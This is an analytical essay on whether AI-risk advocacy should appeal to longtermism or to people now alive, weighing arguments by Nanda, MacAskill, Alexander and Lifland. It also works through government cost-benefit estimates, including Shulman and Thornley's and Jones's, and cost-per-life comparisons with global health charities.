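He illustrated this with a hypothetical researcher who, while studying a bed net programme, discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now living. The researcher's job is then to convince everyone that this is true, and nobody needs to hear the worldview that first led the researcher to study bed nets.

The argument had some appeal for people who disliked longtermism. Ball (2022), in *More Longtermism*, called it "pretty compelling" shortly after writing a post against longtermism, though he still disagreed with many of the underlying premises. But the parasite in Yglesias's example is *very likely* to kill everyone. If the chance were one in a thousand, people would reasonably ask what else they could do with the money, and the answer would again depend on their values.

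Eli Lifland, later one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, had made roughly this objection a week or so earlier. His rough cost estimates suggested that people might need to care about future generations before they put existential risk well ahead of other causes. Yglesias answered in Slow Boring that the idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He wrote five columns a week, and said that devoting them all to AI would bore his readers without helping anyone. He also gave 10% of his subscription revenue to global health charities, and said this didn't stop him from doing nearly everything he usefully could about AI. When Lifland replied that people choosing a career do have to prioritise, Yglesias agreed that his logic didn't apply to them, though he found the movement's focus on careers a bit eccentric. This was a large concession, because Nanda had mostly been writing about careers.

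### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill joined the discussion late, as early reviews of *What We Owe the Future* were appearing. In a long comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he made the fullest case in the exchange for leading with longtermism, though he ended by suggesting that people promote both ideas and see how each caught on.

MacAskill's main principle was to promote goals rather than means. People who share a goal can change their methods when circumstances change, but people who have learned only a method may keep using it after it stops helping. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, those people may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. The campaigns against nuclear power in the 1970s left environmentalists hostile to what he considers one of the best clean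 technologies available.

Longtermists see preventing extinction as only one way to bring about a good future. MacAskill thought that a large share of the future's expected value could be lost even if researchers solved the alignment problem and got AI systems to do what people intend. People might then use those systems to make bad values permanent. Someone who joined the field to stop AI from killing everyone might see no reason to work on preventing that. MacAskill also warned that talk of AI's importance could make some listeners eager to build it faster.

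He then asked what would happen if AI progress slowed considerably over the next ten years and the danger seemed less near. Longtermists would move on to whatever else would most help the future. People who had joined because of the immediate threat would "just do whatever instead", and those who had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

This prediction is plausible but untested, because forecasts of dangerous AI have moved closer since 2022 and there has been no long lull in which to compare the two kinds of recruit. Drifting away would also be less clearly a failure than MacAskill suggests. If the danger to living people really had passed, someone who joined to protect them would be right to work on something else, and only a person who had wanted longtermists all along would be disappointed. The damage to the movement's reputation is a stronger point, because people would be less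 likely to believe the next warning, even if it were correct.

MacAskill's other principle was to promote the ideas you believe most robustly, which are those you are least likely to give up in the next ten years and which ideally don't depend on a long chain of speculative claims. For him, the moderate form of longtermism was such an idea. He accepted that others might be surer of AI's importance, and for them the same principle favors leading with AI. Nanda was surer of it, and protecting people now alive was also much closer to Nanda's fundamental goal than to MacAskill's, so both principles supported the opening Nanda had already chosen.

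A commenter on Nanda's post worried that people who accept the danger of AI without sharing longtermists' moral views might be more willing to accept some extra risk in exchange for power. The commenter thought there was "a fairly compelling story" in which the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI agreed with several, but not all, of the premises about AI risk. That is conjecture about other people's motives, and a longtermist could just as easily decide that the future would be safest under their own control.

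Fear has other drawbacks as a lasting motive. A psychology professor who replied to Alexander agreed that danger grabs attention, but thought that people who already understood it needed an attractive picture of the future to protect them from burnout and fatalism. Another commenter wanted people to care about extinction out of concern for others, because the survivors would still have to decide how to treat everyone else. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, whose remarks the forum collects in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, supported both Nanda and Alexander, though he endorsed Nanda's approach only if it didn't lead to extremist actions. He had made a 2020 research agenda explicitly about existential safety because he didn't want people to treat the problem as distant and put it off.

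MacAskill mostly recommended humility about which opening persuades more people. Listeners to Ezra Klein's podcast and Tyler Cowen's are very similar compared with the rest of the world, yet different messages appeal to each group. "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn" are close in meaning but get very different reactions. People who have spent years on a subject also find it hard to imagine hearing about it for the first time.

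He nevertheless suspected that moderate longtermism would win people over more easily. He cited some message tests and the mostly positive early coverage of his book. Critics of the book had objected more to Elon Musk's endorsement, the movement's billionaires and utilitarianism than to longtermism itself. He had also noticed that many people hate talk of AI risk and see it as a tech-bro preoccupation or a doomsday cult. Like most of his colleagues, he believed that most existential risk came from AI, so an advocate who opened with existential risk would soon be talking about AI anyway. The hostility he described was real, but he had seen it mainly on Twitter, and favourable coverage of one book doesn't show how its readers would have reacted to a different opening.

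### A broad tent

Nanda found MacAskill's reply mostly reasonable and was much happier to see people promote the moderate form of longtermism than the strong one. But he argued that nobody works on AI risk without believing that AI is risky, so advocates who start with longtermism must still make that harder case as well as the case for longtermism. He thought very few people would accept the danger and then choose another problem because they didn't care about future generations. He wrote "more power to them" about anyone who honestly reasoned that way.

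He also hoped the field would be "a broad tent" in which people who rejected longtermism would be comfortable. He thought people shouldn't have to agree on a contested question in moral philosophy to join. He worried that someone who already accepted that AI was dangerous might still walk away if colleagues described their work as an abstract philosophical problem about 10³⁰ future people.

Nanda conceded that it was harder to persuade people of AI risk than of longtermism, though he suspected that advocates had spent much less time refining their message about AI. He also allowed that longtermism might attract people who were interested in the philosophy and stayed long enough to hear about AI. But he doubted that slowly spreading concern for future generations would achieve much if AI was going to transform the world within 20 years.

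### How likely the catastrophe has to be

Nanda's point that longtermism only adds to the work is wrong because the two openings need different claims about AI, as a commenter on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* explained. If the long-run future is enormously valuable, a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years still makes AI an extremely important problem, perhaps the most important one. Without that value, AI is urgent only if the chance is around 1%, or even tens of per cent. The commenter described the arguments for figures that high as "usually brittle pieces of mathematical philosophy" and thought it relatively easy to produce equally brittle ones for a low figure. Their own estimate came from a feeling developed over years of work on the subject, which they could offer a stranger only as testimony.

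This could reverse Nanda's conclusion. Suppose that in an audience of 100, 30 people would accept that the risk is 10%, and 60 would accept that it is at least 0.1%. If more than half of those 60 also care a great deal about future generations, the longtermist argument would convince more people than the near-term one.

Another commenter described trying to make the present-lives argument at a party. The speaker has to persuade someone that transformative AI will probably arrive within 10 or 30 years, and then that it has a significant chance of killing everyone, or at least a hundred million people. The commenter thought it was hard to do either "without sounding a little nuts". Arguing for a risk of only 1% doesn't solve the problem, because many people treat 1% as zero. The commenter found that explaining why a 1% risk matters can end up sounding a lot like longtermism.

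A teacher of the introductory courses avoided this problem by converting the probabilities into expected deaths per year. A 10% chance of extinction within a century is about one in a thousand each year, or 7 million deaths a year on average, which the teacher put at roughly 17 times the toll of malaria. A 1% chance comes to 700,000 deaths a year, which is still as serious as malaria and gets far less attention. At 0.1%, or 70,000 deaths a year, the teacher no longer thought AI deserved as many resources as likelier problems. By this estimate, the present-lives argument starts to weaken just below Nanda's 1%, though counting deaths doesn't show how much it would cost to prevent them. The teacher added that the method worked on people who had already spent weeks learning to think about charity in numbers.

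Since 2022 the shorter forecasts have made the first half of the party conversation much easier, but they don't help with the second half.

### Recruiting with a reason that isn't your own

Nanda could comfortably lead with the present-lives argument because he cared far more about living people than about the distant future, but many of the people he was advising would be giving a reason that was not their own. One commenter disliked even MacAskill's use of the word "memes" for the competing ideas, because it sounded to them more like tricking people into a belief than helping them judge it.

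Lifland pressed this objection hardest in an August 2022 post, remarking that it seemed suspiciously convenient for people who valued future generations and people who didn't to arrive at exactly the same priorities. Alexander had argued that the difference rarely mattered, partly because $30 million could probably buy much more safety than it would need to match the best charities. Lifland thought this was far from obvious.

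Alexander replied in the comments that he had trouble seeing which practical question the calculations were supposed to answer. Ordinary people, he argued, wouldn't consult a cost-effectiveness estimate to choose between stopping everyone they love from dying and giving chickens bigger cages. The effective altruism movement didn't follow such estimates to their conclusion either, since it spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined. A perfect philosopher would also have to settle a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether extinction would be partly good because it would end animal suffering. Alexander's own longtermism, "such as it is", rested on the simpler view that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

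Lifland answered that he had been asking how to talk to people whose help you want. He said that if it is very unclear whether concern for the near term leads to the same priorities, telling people that it does "feels intellectually dishonest to some extent". He would feel better if advocates openly acknowledged that much of their concern came from thinking extinction is especially bad, which he noted Alexander had just done but had not done in his original post. He considered honesty most important with people who might work on the problem directly. He was less sure about donors, and less sure still about policymakers.

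Leaving out your strongest reason isn't a lie. People do it whenever they appeal to what a listener cares about, and Alexander sincerely believed that AI might kill the people he was addressing. It becomes a problem when the advocate doubts that the stated reason justifies the request. A voter who supports AI safety rules gives up very little, so a modest risk to living people may be enough to justify that. A graduate who leaves a career in global health to work on AI is making the comparison that Lifland thought might depend on future generations. If the recruiter agrees with Lifland but doesn't say so, the graduate has good reason to feel misled.

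Lifland's order of audiences makes some sense if you look at what each person gives up. It makes less sense for policymakers, who decide on behalf of millions of others and have a strong claim to know why someone is lobbying them.

The two sides disagreed less about what to tell newcomers than their arguments suggest. Lifland recommended introducing the risks before the word "longtermism", then explaining that part of the reason to prioritize them is the long future humanity could have if it avoids them. Nanda, in an exchange under his own post, had already agreed that courses could keep some longtermism after the material on risk, as long as students knew they could work on AI without accepting it. Alexander's remark that extinction would be extra bad would fit easily into that later explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to think tens of thousands of years ahead.

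## The cost-benefit case for governments

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on saving the lives of people alive today. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in October 2021 that this method was enough to justify work on existential risk. He made the case in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, four months before Nanda's post. He thought the main reason to prioritize the work was factual rather than philosophical. He argued that a disaster that kills billions of people is alarmingly likely, and that people can make it less likely at a reasonable cost.

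Shulman's calculation began with the amount US agencies would pay to save one American, up to about $4 million, which makes the lives of all Americans worth about $1,300 trillion. Ord had put the existential risk over the next century at about one in six. Removing one per cent of that risk would be worth $2.2 trillion, counting American lives alone. Shulman expected that well-chosen projects could do this with benefits more than a thousand times their costs.

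Similar reasoning helped NASA get money to search for asteroids, even though, as Shulman said, an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every 100 million years. He thought other threats got less money mainly because rare disasters have little political appeal. Governments spend more on flood defences in the years after a flood, then lose interest as memories fade, although the risk hasn't changed.

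The interview sketch had no itemised costs, and it treated a death in ninety years as equal to a death tomorrow, which government economists don't do. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, itemised the costs and discounted future deaths in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*.

### The value of a statistical life

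Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

European agencies tend to estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. American agencies rely mainly on how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

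The method is most reliable for small changes in risk, because those are the changes people put a price on. No country could pay $1,300 trillion to save all its citizens. The measures Shulman and Thornley recommend would lower each American's risk of death by only about one in 18,000 a year, which is well within the range agencies normally deal with.

### From a 17% risk to $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They convert these into a personal risk as follows:

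- The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% risk over the century.
- If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade.
- The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe would kill any given American with a probability of at least 5/9.
- Each American's risk of dying this way in the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

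They then estimate the cost of a package of measures for the US government. The items total $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly $300 billion of the itemized total is for biological threats, including $122 billion for an observatory that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety and governance up to another $10 billion.

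They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million people, this saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays at the start of the decade and the benefit comes only at the end, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion (1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰).

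So the package passes the cost-benefit test, with benefits of about $1.60 for every dollar spent. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion, which is more than the package costs. The package would therefore pass even if nobody cared about future generations or foreigners, which makes this a present-lives argument.

The inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the higher of the two discount rates that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. With the figures that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the result changes a great deal:

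| | Cautious inputs | Less cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk this decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit per dollar | $1.60 | $20 |

The benefit grows about twelvefold. A factor of five comes from assuming a larger cut in risk, which is the assumption with the least evidence.

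A government cost-benefit test is also far easier to pass than a comparison with the best charities. A commenter on Lifland's *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would pass the US test if it cost less than $16.5 trillion, but would save lives more cheaply than the top recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell only if it cost less than $234 billion.

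### What the AI programme would have to achieve

AI accounts for only about 3% of the itemised cost. Shulman and Thornley don't test AI spending separately, but their figures can be used to do so. If lowering the risk of catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion AI programme pays for itself if it lowers that risk by 0.1 × 10 / 646, or about 0.0015 percentage points (one chance in 65,000). If only the life-years of people already alive count, the required reduction rises to about 0.0019 points.

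Ord's 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% per decade, so the programme would need to remove only about 1/700 of that decade's risk. If the risk were a hundred times lower, the programme would need to remove about 15% of it, which would be a lot for a $10 billion programme to achieve. If the risk this decade were only 0.001%, the programme would fail the test even if it eliminated the risk.

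If a tenth of the benefit that Greaves and MacAskill guessed in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" came in the next decade, spending $10 billion would lower that decade's risk by 0.001 percentage points, slightly too little to justify the cost. The same programme would easily pass the cost-benefit test if the 5% survey median replaced their deliberately low 0.1% risk.

### The weakest inputs

The $646 billion figure does not depend directly on the 17% risk estimate. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points, which has the same benefit whether the original risk was 17% or 70%. The risk estimate matters because it makes that cut believable, as 0.1 points is only about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk.

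To defend the 0.1-point figure, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match everything we know about ours but vary in everything we don't know. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every 1,000 such worlds. This helps explain the figure but isn't evidence for it, and they acknowledge that they don't have space for a full defence. On the cautious inputs, the package breaks even at about 0.062 points, so it would fail the cost-benefit test if their guess were even moderately too high.

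The argument for the biological measures is much better than the one for the AI programme. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year, so the measures would have to prevent only a fifth of them to achieve that reduction. There is no comparable record for AI, so the argument for the AI programme depends on judgement about something that has never happened.

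Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk is the product of two personal judgements: a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120, and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. As with Carlsmith's estimate, the catastrophe need not kill most people, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of the 10% as a risk of at least five billion deaths. The 5% median in the survey of machine learning researchers they cite likewise covers "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. Shulman and Thornley also note that in an earlier survey researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in the wording.

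Spreading the risk evenly over the century is also questionable, and they concede that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away. Forecasts have since shifted towards an earlier date, which helps their case.

The result can also be checked by counting years of life, as health services do, because a catastrophe would kill old and young alike. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion and the package barely passes. American researchers often use $50,000 for medical treatments, and at that figure the package as a whole fails. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. They believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

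Ord raised further doubts when Thornley posted a draft on the EA Forum. He liked the project and agreed that concern for living people could justify substantial government spending, but he didn't think these numbers would secure enough of it. He pointed out that a cost-benefit test applies to each additional dollar, not only to the average. If the whole package barely passes, its less effective parts probably fail, and the government should fund something smaller.

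The argument is also weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people to protect, and by Ord's estimate its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure. If Britain paid for the same package, the benefits to Britain would be about 25 times smaller, and even the less cautious benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall below one.

Thornley answered that the main calculation combined several cautious assumptions, and that with more reasonable ones each measure might well pass by itself. After Ord and another commenter raised the point, he wrote a paragraph with less conservative ratios for the final draft. He suggested that smaller countries could share the cost, and cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which was worthwhile for the United States alone and even more so once other countries joined. Ord replied that such agreements are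 notoriously hard to reach, and that a case that depends on them is weaker.

Ord's point about Britain weakens the case for the package much more than the case for AI safety. With the less cautious inputs, a $10 billion AI programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.016 percentage points, or one chance in 6,400, to pass a cost-benefit test for Britain. That is a much larger reduction than the United States would need, but still a small part of a 1% risk.

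Ord and Thornley also disagreed about speculative estimates. Ord noted that government analysts usually disapprove of basing large spending decisions on them. Thornley said that a speculative but unbiased estimate is just as likely to be too low as too high. He is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to treat a risk as zero. But it is hard to establish that these estimates are unbiased, because most of the people who publish them already worry about the subject.

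### The same test for AI alone

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes an economist's approach to AI risk alone. It starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

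His rule of thumb gives how much a society should spend on reducing the risk, as a percentage of its consumption. It multiplies three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1% (he uses 0.01), the risk itself (1%), and the value of an average American's remaining life (about 180 times a year's consumption). The product is 1.8%.

Jones then built a fuller model in which the risk arrives after ten years and money can remove at most half of it. He assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, and he gave no weight to future generations. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade if the risk is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. When he varied the inputs at random, optimal spending averaged over 8% of GDP a year, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in most cases. In the exceptions, the risk was low and money did little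 to reduce it.

These sums are far larger than the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, which is less than 0.2% of GDP a year. Much of the difference is because Jones looks for the best level of spending, while they ask whether a particular list of measures is worth its cost. He has no better evidence than they do about how effective the spending would be, and he tries values ranging from useless to almost completely effective.

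His conclusion can still hold if spending is much less effective than he assumes, though. If it were ten times less effective than in his rule of thumb, the recommended amount would be 0.18% of GDP, or about $50 billion a year. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculated that even with a 1% risk, a planner acting for society's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. Their planner makes this sacrifice forever, so the result is less useful than Jones's for judging what people alive today should do for their own sake.

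### Why strong longtermism "overshoots"

Governments can use a cost-benefit test to decide when to stop spending as well as when to start. Shulman and Thornley think the best-known longtermist argument cannot tell them when to stop. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, even a minuscule reduction in risk justifies extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They call this overshooting. For example, if each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives is valued at $7 million, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth $700 trillion, about 25 times what the United States produces in a year.

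A government that accepted this valuation could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. It could build underground colonies and train their residents, who would never have contact with the outside world, to restart civilisation. To pay for this it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and other programmes that do little for humanity's survival, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

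They argue that longtermists would lose little if governments applied only the ordinary cost-benefit test. The best ways to reduce existential risk, including AI safety work, also save lives cheaply in the near term, so a government using that test would fund them anyway. Once it has, further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak removes half a percentage point. If an observatory then halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, it removes only a quarter of a point, compared with the half a point it would have removed without the safer research.

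This example shows why returns diminish, but not how fast they actually do. Ord thought the gap between the two policies would be wider than Shulman and Thornley suggest, because he expected the ordinary test to justify a smaller package.

Shulman and Thornley still give longtermism a secondary role. People are willing to pay something for moral causes that don't benefit them, and a government can count that in a cost-benefit analysis. The US Justice Department, for example, once counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start rebuilding.

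Longtermists are free to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit, in private as well as in public, not to push governments beyond what citizens would accept. They think longtermists owe their fellow citizens this respect, and that without such a commitment others would have reason to fear what longtermists might do with political power.

Ord strongly disagreed that it is undemocratic to appeal to the interests of future generations. He argued that voters elect representatives partly to lead, and that people admire leaders who saw moral truths before the public did, as in the ending of slavery. Thornley said he agreed, and that his objection was to governments imposing heavy burdens far beyond what the present generation would willingly bear. Both thought it would be wrong to halve everyone's income to lower existential risk by one in a million, but neither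 thought a $10 million safety rule would be undemocratic just because it was a poor use of money.

Ord also thought the overshooting argument was an objection to a policy that no serious longtermist supports. Someone can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to the sacrifices a government may demand. Most people who think foreigners matter equally already accept such limits. In *The Precipice* he had proposed raising the world's spending on existential risk from less than 0.001% of its output to at least a hundred times as much, and perhaps eventually to 1%. He thought this was close to Shulman and Thornley's figure of $400 billion, which is about 2% of a year's American output, but Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion was to be spent over a decade.

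Thornley accepted that many longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said they leave governments without a threshold for how much risk reduction $1 billion has to buy. This is a good reply to Ord's 1%, a reasonable round number that he doesn't derive from anything. The ordinary cost-benefit test supplies a threshold, but with AI, officials would still have to guess whether a programme met it.

### Whether governments apply the test to AI

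Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required American agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies neglected the comparison. Shulman and Thornley say this method "has so far been underused" in catastrophe prevention. The orders they cite cover regulations, but most of the package they propose is direct spending.

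A rule restricting AI development would need a different calculation, because it could delay benefits of AI such as new medicines. The $10 billion for AI safety and governance doesn't include the cost of such delays. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also weighs costs and benefits but reaches the opposite conclusion. He sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, on the grounds that the benefits of progress are certain and experts don't agree that the danger exists.

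Disagreement among experts doesn't settle the matter, because an analyst would multiply the harm by its probability rather than ignore it. McGinnis's argument works only if the probability is very low or the lost benefits are very large. The second is a serious possibility, since Jones found in earlier work that people might rationally accept a fairly large risk of extinction to get AI if it also lowered death rates. Cass Sunstein, a prominent advocate of cost-benefit analysis, doesn't recommend it for catastrophic risks. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, he asks only that regulators achieve their aims by the least costly means.

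The closest thing to an official test that Shulman and Thornley mention is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a bill that a US Senate committee approved in 2022. It called for giving Congress a detailed assessment of the risks, with expert estimates and recommendations for action. Such an assessment could replace Ord's personal estimates with official ones, but a cost-benefit test would also need an estimate of how much each programme would reduce the risk. The calculations for AI alone, by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner, are academic models, not government appraisals.

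Ord doubted that passing a cost-benefit test would matter much to elected politicians. He thought cost-benefit analysis could influence civil servants who make routine decisions, but that many voters and politicians find it boring or even repellent. Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a standard for what governments should fund, and that advocates could use other reasons, including longtermist ones, to win support for whatever met it.

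## Whether concern for people now alive is enough

The best charities save lives for far less money than governments do, so passing a government's cost-benefit test doesn't show that a donor or a graduate who cares only about people now alive should put AI risk first. In an exchange on the EA Forum, Thornley wrote that the more optimistic figures in his chapter with Shulman imply that saving the life of one person now alive costs about $9,000, and that the same money would save about two people from malaria.

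The comparison needs one formula:

cost per life saved = spending ÷ (people alive × risk that they all die × share of that risk removed)

Alexander gives a short version of this calculation in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, since roughly seven billion people are alive. Charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save 7,000 people for about $30 million. If only present people count, spending $30 million on AI safety must lower the risk by more than one in a million to be the better buy.

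Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face a close choice of this kind. He wrote that nobody can reliably calculate numbers that small, and that $30 million could probably buy much more safety. To make the two moral views disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million present lives, and only a longtermist has a reason to prefer the second. He thought that nobody has the first option in practice.

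Lifland was less sure. Alexander's break-even rate of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is equivalent to $3 billion for 0.01 percentage points. The target for one proposed grant fund was to spend between $100 million and $1 billion per 0.01 points, which is only 3 to 30 times better. Estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Lifland also thought people have to act on tiny reductions all the time, because a day's work by an average safety researcher presumably lowers the risk by less than one in a million.

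### Lifland's estimates

In August 2022 Lifland compared the main options, counting only current lives:

| Work | Cost per life saved | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as effective as global health, with animals converted into human lives |
| Engineered disease | $1,000 | A published estimate of about $104,000, made roughly 100 times more optimistic |
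| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% chance of a war that kills five billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

For AI, Lifland used Ord's estimate of a 10% risk and 80,000 Hours' claim that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He read the 1% as a share of the risk rather than a whole percentage point, and guessed that the spending would have to continue for 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. Eight billion people × 10% × 1% is eight million lives, so the cost is $375 per life.

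In a 2017 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin estimated that doubling the effort on the problem would cut the risk by around 1%. The whole field had about $10 million a year at the time. The 1% was a judgement, because although the profile drew on interviews with people who worked on AI or AI safety, none of them could have observed how much a catastrophe's probability falls when funding doubles.

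If either the risk or the share of it removed is ten times smaller than Lifland assumed, the cost per life rises to $3,750, still slightly less than through global health. If both are ten times smaller, it rises to $37,500, about eight times the cost through global health. An error of only 20% would eliminate the advantage of AI risk work over animal welfare.

The order of the other rows is also uncertain. Lifland said he was assuming that money reduces nuclear risk as easily as biological risk, but he made the biological estimate 100 times more optimistic and the nuclear one only ten times. If he had treated them alike, nuclear work would have cost about $125 a life and ranked first. But his method also made nuclear work look cheaper than it should, because it combined a 40% chance of a nuclear war of any size with five billion deaths, the average toll of a full-scale one.

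One commenter estimated that campaigns for better treatment of chickens are 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's, and the commenter knew that most people would find the weight used for chickens too high. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so almost none of the birds that benefit from a campaign are alive when the donor pays for it. A donor who counts only those alive now would have to exclude nearly all of these chickens as well as future generations, and few donors to animal charities would accept that.

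Lifland concluded that work on existential risk and the best alternatives were within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other, which he treated as roughly equal given how little evidence he had. Other advocates have published wider ranges with more confidence. Effective Altruism New Zealand tells donors that AI safety work saves a life for between $1.06 and $1,200. The higher figure is more than a thousand times the lower one, but it is still less than a GiveWell charity needs to save a life, so a reader would conclude that AI safety is the more cost-effective choice on any assumptions.

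Alexander's reply that ordinary people don't consult such estimates is surely right about most voters, but it is less convincing about the people effective altruists recruit. Many of them joined the movement after reading that some charities do a hundred times as much good as others, so they had already agreed to use such estimates when choosing what to support.

### What the next dollar buys

Lifland's $375 is an average over a $3 billion programme, but a donor controls only the next dollar. The commenter who had worked out GiveWell's $234 billion threshold thought this was the main weakness of the present-lives argument. The first billion spent on existential risk would probably do a great deal of good, but the world was likely to spend tens or even hundreds of billions over the following decades, and later spending might achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar. Cutting the risk by one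 percentage point might cost $10 billion now, which would be about 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The next point might cost more than $100 billion, which would be at best twice as cost-effective. The commenter thought that putting existential risk first would probably require giving some weight to future generations, but only a moderate amount.

Lifland wasn't certain that AI safety had any easy gains to use up. Researchers hadn't settled on basic methods, and he didn't know whether past work, apart from bringing people into the field, had done more good than harm. His best guess was that each doubling of total spending reduces the risk by about the same amount. If so, an extra dollar achieves a hundredth as much in a field with a hundred times the spending.

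Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, thought the available grants would reduce AI risk substantially less than Lifland assumed. Alexander asked whether the easy gains were already gone, since longtermist funders complained of trouble finding new things to fund.

These sums omit some of the benefit. Work against pandemics also saves lives in outbreaks that are far from killing everyone, and a commenter cited an estimate that COVID vaccines had saved about 20 million people. The commenter was less confident that AI safety work has side benefits on this scale.

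### Life-years and late catastrophes

The first attempt at this calculation, Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), gave a far higher cost. Lewis assumed that the risk of extinction from all causes was 1% over the century, or about 0.01% a year, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove 1% of it. A year's spending would therefore lower the chance of extinction by roughly one in a million.

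Lewis counted years of life instead of lives. The average person was 38 and could expect to live to 70.5, so if everyone died at once, 7.6 billion people would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. After he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, his model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is less than rich countries pay for much of their health care, but about 90 times the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need. He called the result "good but not the best", and thought people should be suspicious if a cause chosen for the sake of the distant future had also turned out to be the best for people now alive.

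Saving one life costs about $130,000 under Lewis's starting assumptions and $375 under Lifland's. Nearly all of that difference comes from two inputs. Lewis's estimate of the risk is a tenth of Lifland's, and he assumes that removing 1% of it would cost $100 billion over the century, while Lifland assumes $3 billion. Neither had evidence that could show the other was wrong.

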